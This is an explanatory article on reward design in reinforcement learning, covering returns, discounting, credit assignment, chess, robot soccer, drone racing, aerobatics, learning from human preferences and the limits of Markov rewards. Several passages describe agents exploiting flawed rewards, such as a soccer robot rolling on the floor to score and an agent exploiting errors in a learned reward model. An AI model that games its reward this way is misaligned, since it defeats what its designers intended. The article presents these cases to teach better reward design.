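# Reward design in reinforcement learning: scalar rewards, rewards for sub-tasks, and how their values shape behaviour

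## What a reward is and how an agent learns from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts the learning method adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play chess and Go, to control robots and drones, and more recently to train language models to solve mathematical problems and write code. The designer writes the rule that produces the rewards instead of specifying the correct actions. Reward design is the work of choosing that rule well.

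The idea of learning from rewards is older than modern computers. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response when satisfaction closely follows it. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that filled the gaps in its instructions with random choices, kept those choices when it received a "pleasure" signal and cancelled them when it received a "pain" signal. Today, reinforcement learning is contrasted with supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the right answers. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the teacher in supervised learning sets an upper limit on what the pupil can learn. A reinforcement learner doesn't have this limit, because it produces its own examples by acting. It also has much less guidance, because a reward rates what the program did without showing what it should have done.

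### The pizza robot

For example, a robot in a restaurant kitchen might have a task with five sub-tasks: take the pizza from the oven, set it on the board, pick up the cutter, cut the pizza, and serve it. In this basic version, the robot receives a reward of 10 for serving a cut pizza, which ends the run, and no reward for anything else. If it has not served a cut pizza within 100 time steps, the run ends with no reward. The robot can take the pizza out at time step 1, but some sub-tasks take longer than one step, so the earliest it can finish all five is time step 8.

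The *agent* is the program that chooses the robot's actions, and the *environment* is everything else. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. The environment therefore includes the robot's motors and sensors. It also includes the computation of the reward, even if this runs on a chip inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to set it.

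A *state* is the situation as the agent receives it, such as "pizza on the board, uncut, gripper empty". It should include everything about the past that still affects the future. If the robot's state did not distinguish a cut pizza from a whole one, the agent could not tell whether to cut or serve. An *action* is what the agent chooses to do in that state, and it can be as fine as the voltage for one motor or as coarse as "pick up the cutter". A *time step* is one round in which the agent receives a state, chooses an action, and gets back a reward and a new state. Its length in seconds can vary. An *episode* is one complete run. Here it starts with the pizza in the oven and ends when the pizza is served or at the hundredth time step, and the kitchen is then reset. A game of chess is also an episode. Some tasks, such as running a chemical plant, continue with no natural end.

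### Reward, return and value

The *reward* is the single number that the agent receives after each action, and the *reward function* is the rule that determines this number from the situation, the action and the result. This rule can be very short. Sutton and Barto describe an office robot that gets 1 for each empty drink can it collects and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

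An agent that went only by the next reward would get nowhere in the pizza kitchen, where the first seven rewards are zero whatever it does. Reinforcement learning aims instead at the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with a discount for delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The return from the start of the fastest pizza run is therefore 10 × γ⁷. With γ = 0.99 this is 9.32, while a run that serves the pizza only at time step 100 has a return of 3.70. With γ = 0.9 the two returns are 4.78 and 0.0003. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. With γ = 1 both runs have a return of 10, so the return does not favour the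 faster one.

Discounting also helps in comparing ways of behaving in a task that never ends. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, and infinite totals can't be usefully compared. With γ below 1, the same rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, and an *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return. In golf, with a reward of −1 for each stroke, the value of a ball's position is minus the number of strokes the player still needs.

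Reward and value are easy to confuse, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this confusion first among practical pitfalls. A reward covers one step, while a value also takes into account where that step leads. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent moves at random over a five-by-five grid and receives a reward of −1 each time it bumps into the edge. Any move from square A gives a reward of 10 but takes the agent to the bottom edge, where bumps are likely. Any move from square B gives a reward of 5 and takes it to the middle of the grid. With γ = 0.9, square A has a value of 8.8, less than its immediate reward, and square B has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its immediate reward.

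### How a reward changes behaviour

Many learning methods are based on comparing the return with what was expected. Suppose the pizza is on the board and the agent can either pick up the cutter or wait. Its policy gives each action a probability of 50%. So far, four in ten runs from this state have ended with a served pizza, so the expected return, ignoring discounting, is 4.

The agent picks up the cutter, the rest of the run goes well, and the return is 10, which is 6 more than expected. The learning method keeps a score for each of the two actions, starting at 0, and makes each action's probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. It raises the score for picking up the cutter by a small step size, say 0.1, times the extra return of 6, times one minus the action's current probability, which gives 0.1 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It lowers the score for waiting by the same amount. The probability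 of picking up the cutter rises from 50% to about 65%.

In the next run the agent happens to wait, time runs out, and the return is 0. If we keep the expected return at 4 for simplicity, this is 4 less than expected. The same rule lowers the score for waiting, so the probability of picking up the cutter rises to about 75%, even though the agent did not pick it up in that run.

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992 and whose descendants now train language models, makes an action more likely when the return that follows is higher than expected and less likely when it is lower. Designers sometimes overlook that a positive reward is therefore not enough to encourage an action. If the agent expects a return of 4 and gets 3, the action becomes less likely. The algorithm also reinforces every action that came before a higher-than-expected return, including those that didn't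 help produce it.

### Which action earned the reward

That example involved only one action, but a run of the pizza robot contains up to 100 actions and at most one reward. If the robot makes no progress for 52 steps, then does everything right and serves the pizza at step 60, it has to work out which of the 60 actions earned the reward of 10. Marvin Minsky raised the general question in 1961, and researchers call it the *credit assignment problem*. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They illustrate it with a toy task in which the agent makes several choices in a row, but only the first determines whether it ends with a reward of 1 or 0. The later choices are closer in time to the reward but don't affect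 it.

The crude solution is to credit all sixty actions equally. This works given enough runs, because every successful run includes cutting the pizza, while dithering also occurs in failed runs and is penalised there. But the number of runs needed can be very large.

A less wasteful solution is to estimate the value of each state. The return satisfies Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, so the value of a state should equal the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The agent can therefore work out values backwards from the end of the episode. With γ = 0.9, the state just before serving has a value of 10, the one before it 9, the one before that 8.1, and so on down to 4.78 at the start of the fastest run. With these estimates, the agent can credit an action without waiting for the episode to end, because picking up the cutter takes the robot to a state of higher value and wasting a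 step does not.

The agent learns these estimates slowly. In the simplest version, it updates each state's estimate during the run, using only the state that comes next. The first successful run therefore changes only the estimate for the last state. The second also changes the estimate for the state before it, and each later run reaches one state further back towards the oven. *Learning to Play* points out that most games have the same structure: only the final positions have a reward, of −1, 0 or +1, and the learner has to carry it back to all the earlier ones.

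Language models have made the problem of assigning credit to individual actions much larger. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) explains how the terms of reinforcement learning apply to them. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward often arrives once, at the end, for a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Models that browse the web or repair software act over many turns, and runs in one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Several common methods give every token in a run the same credit, so if a wrong step at turn 3 makes the run fail, they penalise the dozens of correct steps after it equally.

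More records of past runs do not necessarily solve this. Zhang defines an action's credit as the difference in average return between copies of the agent that take the action and copies that take a reference action, all starting from exactly the same situation. If the experimenter can restore that situation, the comparison gives an unbiased answer. From records alone, it may be impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract case, which can be adapted to the kitchen. Suppose the robot always uses one cutter on thick crusts and a second cutter on thin ones, every run succeeds, and the records leave out the crust. The first cutter might handle any crust while the second would fail on thick ones, or the second might handle any crust while the first would fail on thin ones. The records would be identical, but the first cutter is the better choice in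 one case and the worse choice in the other.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The pizza robot's reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is almost always zero. The agent has to reach a reward at least once before it has any credit to assign. Suppose an untrained robot chose at random among five actions at every step, and only one was right each time. It would follow the fastest eight-step route about once in 390,000 attempts. Its real chance of success is higher because the 100-step limit also allows slower routes, but many early runs would still end without a reward. When the agent expects a return of 0 and gets 0, its action probabilities don't change.

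A *dense* reward gives information at most time steps, such as a reward at each step in proportion to a walking robot's forward motion. Counting the non-zero rewards is not a reliable way to measure density. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam et al., 2021) notes that adding a positive constant to a sparse reward removes all the zeros but supplies no useful information. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a reward as sparse if the agent receives it only at the goal, or if it is the same non-zero amount at every step, such as −1 until the agent leaves a maze. In the maze, a step towards the exit earns the same reward as a step away from it, so only the total at the end distinguishes a short run from a long one.

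Arumugam and colleagues argue that credit assignment depends on how much an action in a given state reveals about the return. When an untrained agent has a sparse reward, its actions can reveal almost nothing, and then any method of assigning credit has little information to use. Designers often respond by adding rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping.

### Purpose, reward function and policy

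People who ask what a robot is "trying to do" may mean the designer's purpose, the reward function or the policy. The pizza robot's designer wants, roughly, for a customer to get a hot, decently cut pizza and for the kitchen to stay undamaged. The reward function captures much less of this, since it gives a reward of 10 when the robot serves a cut pizza and 0 otherwise. The policy is the set of action probabilities learned in training, and it need not match the purpose or earn the highest return.

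Reinforcement learning is based on the assumption that a sum of rewards can express any goal, which Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis. Even if that is true, a particular reward function may express the wrong goal. For example, the robot receives a reward of 10 even if it makes only a single ragged cut through the middle of the pizza, or knocks a stack of plates to the floor before serving a perfect one. More training does not correct this, because the robot learns only from the reward.

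The policy also depends on the agent's experience during training, so it may not maximise the reward. If the robot never served a pizza in training, the reward of 10 for serving one had no effect on its policy. If it served thousands from one oven, it may have learned movements that work only with that oven. If two policies earn the same return, such as cutting from the left or from the right, chance events early in training may determine which one the robot learns.

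A robot can therefore perform badly for different reasons, and the return helps to tell them apart. If it serves ragged pizzas and receives 10 for each, it has learned to do what the reward function rewards, and the designer has to change the function. If it wanders about and receives 0, the reward function may be good but the robot has not yet learned from it, perhaps because the reward is too sparse to find.

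## Choosing what the number measures: chess, soccer and stunt flying

The designer of the pizza robot chose to count served pizzas, which are easy to detect and fairly close to what the restaurant wants. Some activities make this choice easier than others. Every game of chess ends with an official result. Soccer also has a score, but a beginner can play for a long time without changing it. A drone race can be timed, but a stunt such as a backflip has no standard score, so someone has to invent one.

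### Chess: only the result counts

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In chess, its reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. It gets no reward for capturing pieces, and Sutton and Barto advise against giving one.

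A chess program still has to compare positions in the middle of the game, because that is where it chooses most of its moves. Strong programs used to do this with formulas written by people. The 2016 version of Stockfish, that year's champion program, measured features such as the pieces on the board, their mobility, the pawn structure and king safety. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. The formula was accurate only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, so the program had to play out any exchanges before applying it.

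AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions from game results alone. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a number *v*, which estimates the final result. After each game, the training method adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (*z* − *v*)² between the actual result *z* and the *v* of each position in that game. A single game is weak evidence about any one position, since a player can blunder on move 20 and still win. Over many games these accidents average out, because the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average result.

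Suppose similar positions come up in 1,000 games, and the player to move wins 550 of them, draws 300 and loses 150. The best estimate of their value is then (550 − 150)/1,000 = 0.40. If players with an exposed king lose more often, the network learns to give such positions a lower value, although nobody wrote a rule about kings. A reward with three possible values, given once per game, can thus lead to detailed judgements about positions it does not score directly.

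The program uses these estimates to look ahead. It explores the lines of play that the network rates as promising, averages *v* over the positions it reaches, and favours moves with a high average. The network then learns to predict the moves that this search selects, and the improved network plays the next games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

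Unlike the pizza robot, AlphaZero has an opponent of equal skill, because it plays against itself. It therefore doesn't share the robot's difficulty in finding a first reward. Even when both players are bad, any game that isn't a draw gives one of them +1 and the other −1, so AlphaZero can learn from the start.

Even in chess, the designer has to choose what a draw is worth. A safe position that leads to 400 wins and 600 draws in 1,000 games has a value of 0.40, the same as the riskier position above. If a draw were worth −0.5, the safe position would have a value of 0.10 and the risky one 0.25, and the program would learn to take more risks. This choice did not arise for AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, because it estimated only the probability of winning.

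### Soccer: a clear score that rarely changes

A goal in soccer is as easy to define as checkmate, but a robot has to stand, walk and kick before it can score one. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a humanoid robot 51 cm tall to play one against one on a pitch five metres by four. The program sets target positions for 20 joints 40 times a second, so a 50-second episode contains 2,000 actions. It learned entirely in simulation and then ran on real robots without further training.

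They first tried the obvious reward, based only on goals scored and conceded. The robot learned to score but never to get up. It rolled across the floor to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. When the team added rewards for walking and a penalty for being on the ground, the robot learned to get up and then stood still. In both cases it had found a behaviour that earned more reward than its other early attempts, and further training did not change that behaviour.

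The solution was to divide the training into two stages. In the first, one policy learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately and stayed down. A separate policy learned to get up, with a reward for matching poses from the manufacturer's get-up routine. In the second stage, a single agent learned to play the full game against earlier copies of itself. At first, the training method pulled the agent's actions towards those of the get-up policy when it was on the ground and those of the scoring policy when it was upright. Once the agent's expected return passed a set threshold, this pull was removed and it learned from the reward alone.

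The total reward at each step is a weighted sum of these terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight when learning to score | Weight in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | +1 for a goal | 1000 | 1000 |
| Conceding | −1 for an opponent's goal | 0 | 1000 |
| Velocity to ball | Speed towards the ball | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Velocity | Forward speed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interference | Penalty for certain movements within 1 m of the opponent | 1 | 1 |
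| Termination | −1 while on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal penalty area | not used | 0.5 |
| Upright | +1 if the body tilts by less than 0.2 radians (about 11°), falling to 0 at 0.4 radians | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Joint torque | Penalty for the torque at the knees | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Discounting narrows the gap between the reward for a goal and the reward for walking forward. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a goal ten seconds (400 steps) away counts for 1000 × 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 18. Walking forward for ever at 0.57 metres per second, the speed the finished robot reached, is worth 0.057 per step, or 5.7 in total after discounting. The two are roughly equal when the goal is about 13 seconds away.

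The small terms also mattered a good deal. When Haarnoja and colleagues removed the reward for forward speed, the scoring policy learned nothing. When they removed the reward for moving towards the ball, the scoring policy learned more slowly at first but ended up slightly better, while the full-game agent ended up slightly worse. The team also blocked the rolling trick directly by giving an agent in the full game no reward for a goal scored while it was on the ground.

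The trained robot walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for the manufacturer's scripted controller, and got up in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52. In a test where it had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts on the real pitch and 35 of 50 in simulation. It also learned to defend. In all ten trials where a stationary opponent had the ball, the robot first walked to a point between the ball and its own goal, and only then approached. No term in the table rewards standing there. The agent had learned that such positions lead to fewer conceded goals, just as a chess agent learns which positions lead to wins.

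More recent work uses larger robots with onboard cameras, and often narrower measures than a match. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025), the robot finds the ball with its own camera. After a goal in training, only the ball moves to a new position, so the robot has to continue from its current one. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) focuses on kicking when the robot's perception of the ball is unreliable. *HierKick* (Chen et al., 2026) divides the reward into four tasks: approaching the ball, lining up, dribbling and shooting.

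According to *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), the designers of the best shooting systems now adapt a recording of a human kick to the robot's body, reward the robot for following it, and add rewards for what happens to the ball. The recording supplies whole-body coordination, which is hard to produce with a reward for the result alone. The strongest reported result on a full-size humanoid is an average miss of 0.73 metres from a target three metres away, with ball speeds of up to 13.1 metres per second. Every shot gives a distance from the target, so this measure provides much more information than counting goals. But it does not measure whether the robot can play soccer, and the paper notes that this line of work neither broadly trains nor measures general movement around the pitch.

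### Drone racing: a clock that the reward does not use

In a drone race, pilots fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates, and the first to finish wins. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a drone called Swift for these races. Lap time would seem the natural measure, but an untrained drone never completes a lap. Swift instead gets a reward at every step:

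reward = progress + perception + command − crash

The progress term is a constant times (*previous distance to the next gate* − *current distance*), so the drone earns a reward for each metre it moves closer to the gate and loses the same amount for each metre it moves away. The perception term is highest when the camera points at the centre of the next gate. It is included because the drone estimates its position more accurately when it can see the gate. The command term discourages fast rotation and abrupt changes in the controls. The crash term subtracts 5.0 when the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted space, which also ends the episode.

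None of these terms includes time. If we add up the progress rewards between two gates, the intermediate distances cancel out, so the total depends only on how far apart the gates are. A slow lap therefore earns about the same progress reward as a fast one. The drone still learned to fly fast because each training episode lasts at most 1,500 steps, and a faster drone passes more gates in that time. Discounting also favours speed, since it makes early progress count for more.

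Swift raced three human champions in June 2022. According to the University of Zurich, the races took place in an aircraft hangar near the city. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates, and the human pilots had a week to practise on it. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from flying slower.

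Most racing rewards are still based mainly on progress. *E2E-Fly* (2026) compared rewards with and without particular terms and found that a heavily weighted progress term matters most in racing. *SkyDreamer* (2025) combines progress with a penalty for fast rotation and a bonus for passing through a gate. The bonus is largest at the centre of the gate and falls to zero at the edges. *SkyDreamer* leaves out a crash penalty because including one hindered learning in its experiments.

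*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) uses a reward similar to AlphaZero's. Two drones race each other in simulation and are rewarded for winning, with no term for flying fast. Fast flight and racing tactics both emerged, and the policies worked on real drones without further training. So a drone can learn to fly fast without a dense progress reward, at least when it has an opponent to learn against.

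### Stunts: inventing a score

A flip has no destination to reach, so one way to score it is to specify the path the aircraft should follow and penalise every departure from it. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) did this with a radio-controlled helicopter in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*. At each step, the reward was minus a weighted sum of squared errors. For example, with invented weights of 1 per square metre for position and 10 per square radian for heading, drifting by one metre incurs the same penalty as pointing about 18° in the wrong direction.

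The 24 weights therefore determine which mistakes the controller will tolerate. They covered errors in position, speed and orientation, errors that build up over time, the size of the control inputs, and how quickly the inputs change. To set them, the team recorded an expert pilot and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward function that would produce it. It repeatedly adjusts the weights until the resulting controller flies like the expert. The weights it tried along the way were often unsafe to fly on a real helicopter.

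The team kept the idea but adjusted the weights by hand. They looked for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot and changed the weights on those. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, as it had not in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty for rapid changes of input, which gave them their final controller. The approach worked especially well for a manoeuvre called the funnel, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle, tilted steeply, with its tail towards the centre. It completed twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can keep up that standard for one or two circuits. The funnel suits this kind of score because a good funnel passes through the same points every time.

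Good weights do not help much if the path is wrong. A path for a flip has to look like a flip and be one the helicopter can physically fly, which makes it hard to draw by hand. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, inferred such paths from a pilot's demonstrations. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they kept roughly the best five. They could not just average these flights, because the pilot reached each part of the manoeuvre at different times, and an average of several flyable paths may not be flyable. Their algorithm treats each flight as a noisy, unevenly timed copy of the path the pilot intended, and infers that path together with the timing.

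They found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked with a path from this method, which was often not true with paths specified by hand. Much of the trouble with the weights may therefore have come from the path. The helicopters went on to fly whole airshows as well as their pilot did, and often better. They also performed chaos, a stunt often considered the hardest of all, though the pilot had demonstrated only flips on the spot.

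Both helicopter projects needed an expert who could fly the stunt, but the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) needs only a person who can recognise good behaviour. The person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to assign a reward to each step so that the clips people prefer have higher total rewards. The agent trains on these predicted rewards and produces new clips for the person to compare.

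The reward model turns totals into predicted choices with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

Here A and B stand for the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. If the person chooses the second clip, training raises the predicted rewards for that clip and lowers those for the first. The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the prediction. Comparisons can therefore show which of two flips is better, but not whether either is good.

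In this way a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked, but they found the result much less elegant. They judged this themselves, so it is not strong evidence about elegance, but it does show how much work comparisons can save. The learned reward is only an estimate, and DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* warns that an agent can exploit errors in the estimate. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training prevents this, because people see the exploits and vote against them.

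A robot in mid-air looks much the same on its first rotation as on its second, so a reward based only on the current situation can't distinguish a double backflip from a single one. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used a reward model that takes earlier steps into account. Hopper learned the double backflip with this model from 300 comparisons, but failed to learn it with a reward based only on the current step.

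### Stunts with real drones

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, brought these approaches together on a drone. The stunt was the powerloop, a vertical circle that the drone flies again and again. They first wrote a reward by hand:

reward = 0.5 × (speed along the circle) − 3 × (distance from the plane of the circle) − (penalties for jerky commands)

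Speed counts only up to a maximum, and the weights on jerkiness are small (0.008 for rotation commands and 0.0001 for thrust). When the reward's designer compared 1,000 pairs of clips by eye, the clip they preferred had the higher reward in only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties, even though the reward looks like a sensible description of a loop. Choosing at random would give about 50%.

That figure probably makes the formula look worse than it is. The method chose many of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, so they were harder to compare than average, and only one person judged them. The drone trained on the formula also flew the powerloop successfully in the real world. The formula fell short mainly on how the loop looked. Merk and colleagues think that people judge smoothness, timing and overall impression, which are hard to write as a reward for each moment.

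The drone that learned from the human comparisons also flew the powerloop, after 4 hours and 43 minutes of labelling and training. With the same settings and a new set of comparisons, a drone learned to fly a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward. The method is not yet dependable. In tests where the hand-written reward replaced the human judge, the average score was 88% of that from training directly on the reward, but there were only three training runs and their scores varied widely.

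A well-designed score is also no use if the drone never gets far enough into the stunt to earn it. Many of these agents got stuck after half a flip. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with this by starting each training run in a situation that matches the drone's current ability, so the difficulty rises as the drone improves.

The pizza robot's designer has the same options for the cutting. A camera could measure how far each slice is from one-sixth of the pizza, which is an error from a reference. The designer could record a chef and tune the weights on slice size, speed and crumbs until the robot cuts like the chef. Or customers could look at pairs of photographs and choose the pizza they would rather eat. The camera is cheap and consistent, but six equal slices would get full marks even if the cheese had been dragged off. Customers would notice the missing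 cheese, but they couldn't see from the photographs that the cutting was wearing out the robot's wrist.

### Style, safety and fair play

AlphaZero receives +1 for any win, whether it comes on move 30 or move 150, and whether through a brilliant attack or a dull endgame. This may disappoint spectators, but it is consistent with the rules of chess. The reward needs no term for cheating or injury, because the program can choose only legal moves and no move can hurt anyone.

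In soccer, the designers had to put some of this into the reward. Hard steps and kicks damaged the gears in the real robot's knees but not the simulated one's, so the team added the knee penalty, and the finished robots rarely broke a gear. They added the reward for staying upright because leaning forward, which made the robot faster in simulation, made the real one fall over. The interference term encourages fair play. When the robot is within one metre of the opponent, it receives a penalty equal to the cosine of the angle between its direction of movement and the opponent's heading. This is a rough measure of fouling, since a robot can lose reward without touching anybody.

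A human judge misses some things that a formula can measure. Merk and colleagues note that people watching a stunt see the shape of the flight but not how much energy the drone uses or how fast it rotates, and that their verdict depends on the camera angle. Two flights can look equally good even if one strains the motors far more.

Swift's reward did not depend on its opponent. The drone could not perceive the other aircraft, and it tried to minimise its expected time whether it was ahead or behind. Human pilots with a clear lead slow down to avoid a crash. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift may take too much risk when leading and too little when trailing. A reward for winning corrects some of this, because a collision can make the drone lose. It does not discourage a manoeuvre that knocks out only the other drone, unless the designer adds a penalty or the race has a rule against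 it. *On Your Own* (2025), a study of autonomous racing, lists managing races between humans and robots safely as an open problem.

Organisers can also make a race fairer by changing its conditions. Swift left the podium an average of 120 milliseconds before its human opponents because it reacted faster. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the autonomous drones wait for a random 50 to 250 milliseconds after the signal, to match human reactions, and all competitors start at the same distance from the first gate. The human pilot also had two hours of practice before the recorded races. But a motion-capture system around the track gave those drones their own positions and their opponents'. Kaufmann and colleagues had earlier considered this advantage unfair to human pilots and removed it from Swift.

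## Checking whether one number can express the goal

The soccer robot's designers added up rewards for goals, posture and fair play. The total has to rank every way of playing in the order the designers would. If a robot that fouls and scores a lot earns a higher total than a cleaner, weaker one, training favours the fouling robot even if the designers prefer the other. Changing the weights on the three rewards can often correct this. For some goals, though, no reward function gives the right ranking, and a designer who knows the signs can notice this before training starts.

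According to the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, the expected sum of rewards can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) specifies exactly which goals the hypothesis is true of.

### Five conditions on the designer's preferences

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the record of what happened and what the agent did. Because chance plays a part, the preferences must also cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of a perfect pizza and a 10% chance of none. A reward that depends only on the latest step is called a *Markov* reward. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four of these come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

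*Completeness* means that the designer can compare any two prospects. Given a late pizza and a broken plate, the designer must either prefer one or be indifferent between them.

*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. If a designer prefers a ragged pizza to a late one, and a late one to a cold one, they must also prefer a ragged one to a cold one.

*Independence* means that mixing the same alternative into both options does not change the preference. If the designer prefers a ragged pizza to a late one, they must also prefer a coin toss between a ragged pizza and a perfect one to a coin toss between a late pizza and a perfect one.

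*Continuity* means that when the designer ranks three outcomes from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. Suppose the designer prefers a perfectly cut pizza to a ragged one, and a ragged one to a kitchen fire. Then at some probability of fire, perhaps one in a billion, the designer values a gamble between the perfect pizza and the fire the same as a certain ragged pizza. A designer who would accept no extra risk of fire, however small, for a better-cut pizza violates this axiom.

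Under the fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, putting the same step before two different futures may shrink the difference in their value, but it must shrink every such difference by the same factor and never reverse one. Suppose a perfect pizza is worth 10, a ragged one 6 and no pizza 0. If waiting one step multiplies differences by 0.9, the gap between perfect and ragged shrinks from 4 to 3.6, and the gap between perfect and nothing shrinks from 10 to 9. If waiting made the designer prefer the ragged pizza to the perfect one, that preference would violate the axiom.

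When all five axioms hold, the value of a history has a familiar form:

value of (step *t*, then history *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × value of *h*

This is the rule for the return, except that the discount factor γ may differ between transitions. A transition is one step, made up of what the agent observed and the action it took. Serving the pizza could have a factor of 0, because nothing after it counts, and waiting could have a factor of 0.99. A designer who uses the same γ for every transition therefore cannot express some goals that satisfy all the axioms.

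Because of the time axiom, the reward need not depend on the past. With only the other four axioms, the designer could still give every complete history a value and reward the agent at each step with the change in value. But calculating that reward might require a record of everything since the run began.

### A goal that no such reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a very simple goal that a Markov reward cannot express. The agent has two possible actions and must take a different one in each of two situations, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which situation. For example, a robot visits table 1 and then table 2, and puts either salt or pepper on each. The designer wants one of each and doesn't mind which table gets which. The state includes only which table the robot is at.

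The robot visits both tables whatever it does, so the return depends only on these four rewards:

| | Salt | Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | a | b |
| Table 2 | c | d |

Both correct arrangements must earn more than both wrong ones. In particular, salt then pepper must beat salt twice, and pepper then salt must beat pepper twice:

a + d > a + c, so d > c

b + c > b + d, so c > d

No numbers satisfy both inequalities. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor. The goal breaks the time axiom because the earlier step reverses the designer's preference for the later one. After salt on table 1, the designer prefers pepper on table 2, and after pepper on table 1, the designer prefers salt on table 2.

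The designer could still get the tables laid by paying 1 for salt on table 1 and 1 for pepper on table 2. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. But this reward gives 2 to salt on table 1 and pepper on table 2, 1 to each of the wrong arrangements, and 0 to pepper on table 1 and salt on table 2, so it ranks a correct arrangement last.

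Abel and colleagues also describe the goal "always move the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Any of the four directions will do, but no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others. A reward also can't express a preference about situations that never arise, such as what the robot would do in a storeroom it never enters. Bowling and colleagues don't count such a preference as a goal, since policies that differ only there produce the same history.

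If an environment is small and the designer knows how it works, they can efficiently test whether a reward function can express the goal. The designer lists the acceptable policies, and an algorithm searches for rewards that give them all the same return and give less to any other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. The algorithm either finds such a reward function or shows that none exists. In one trial on a small grid with a goal and a fire, the designer accepted only two policies, both very cautious near the fire. A learner trained on the computed reward found one of them. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

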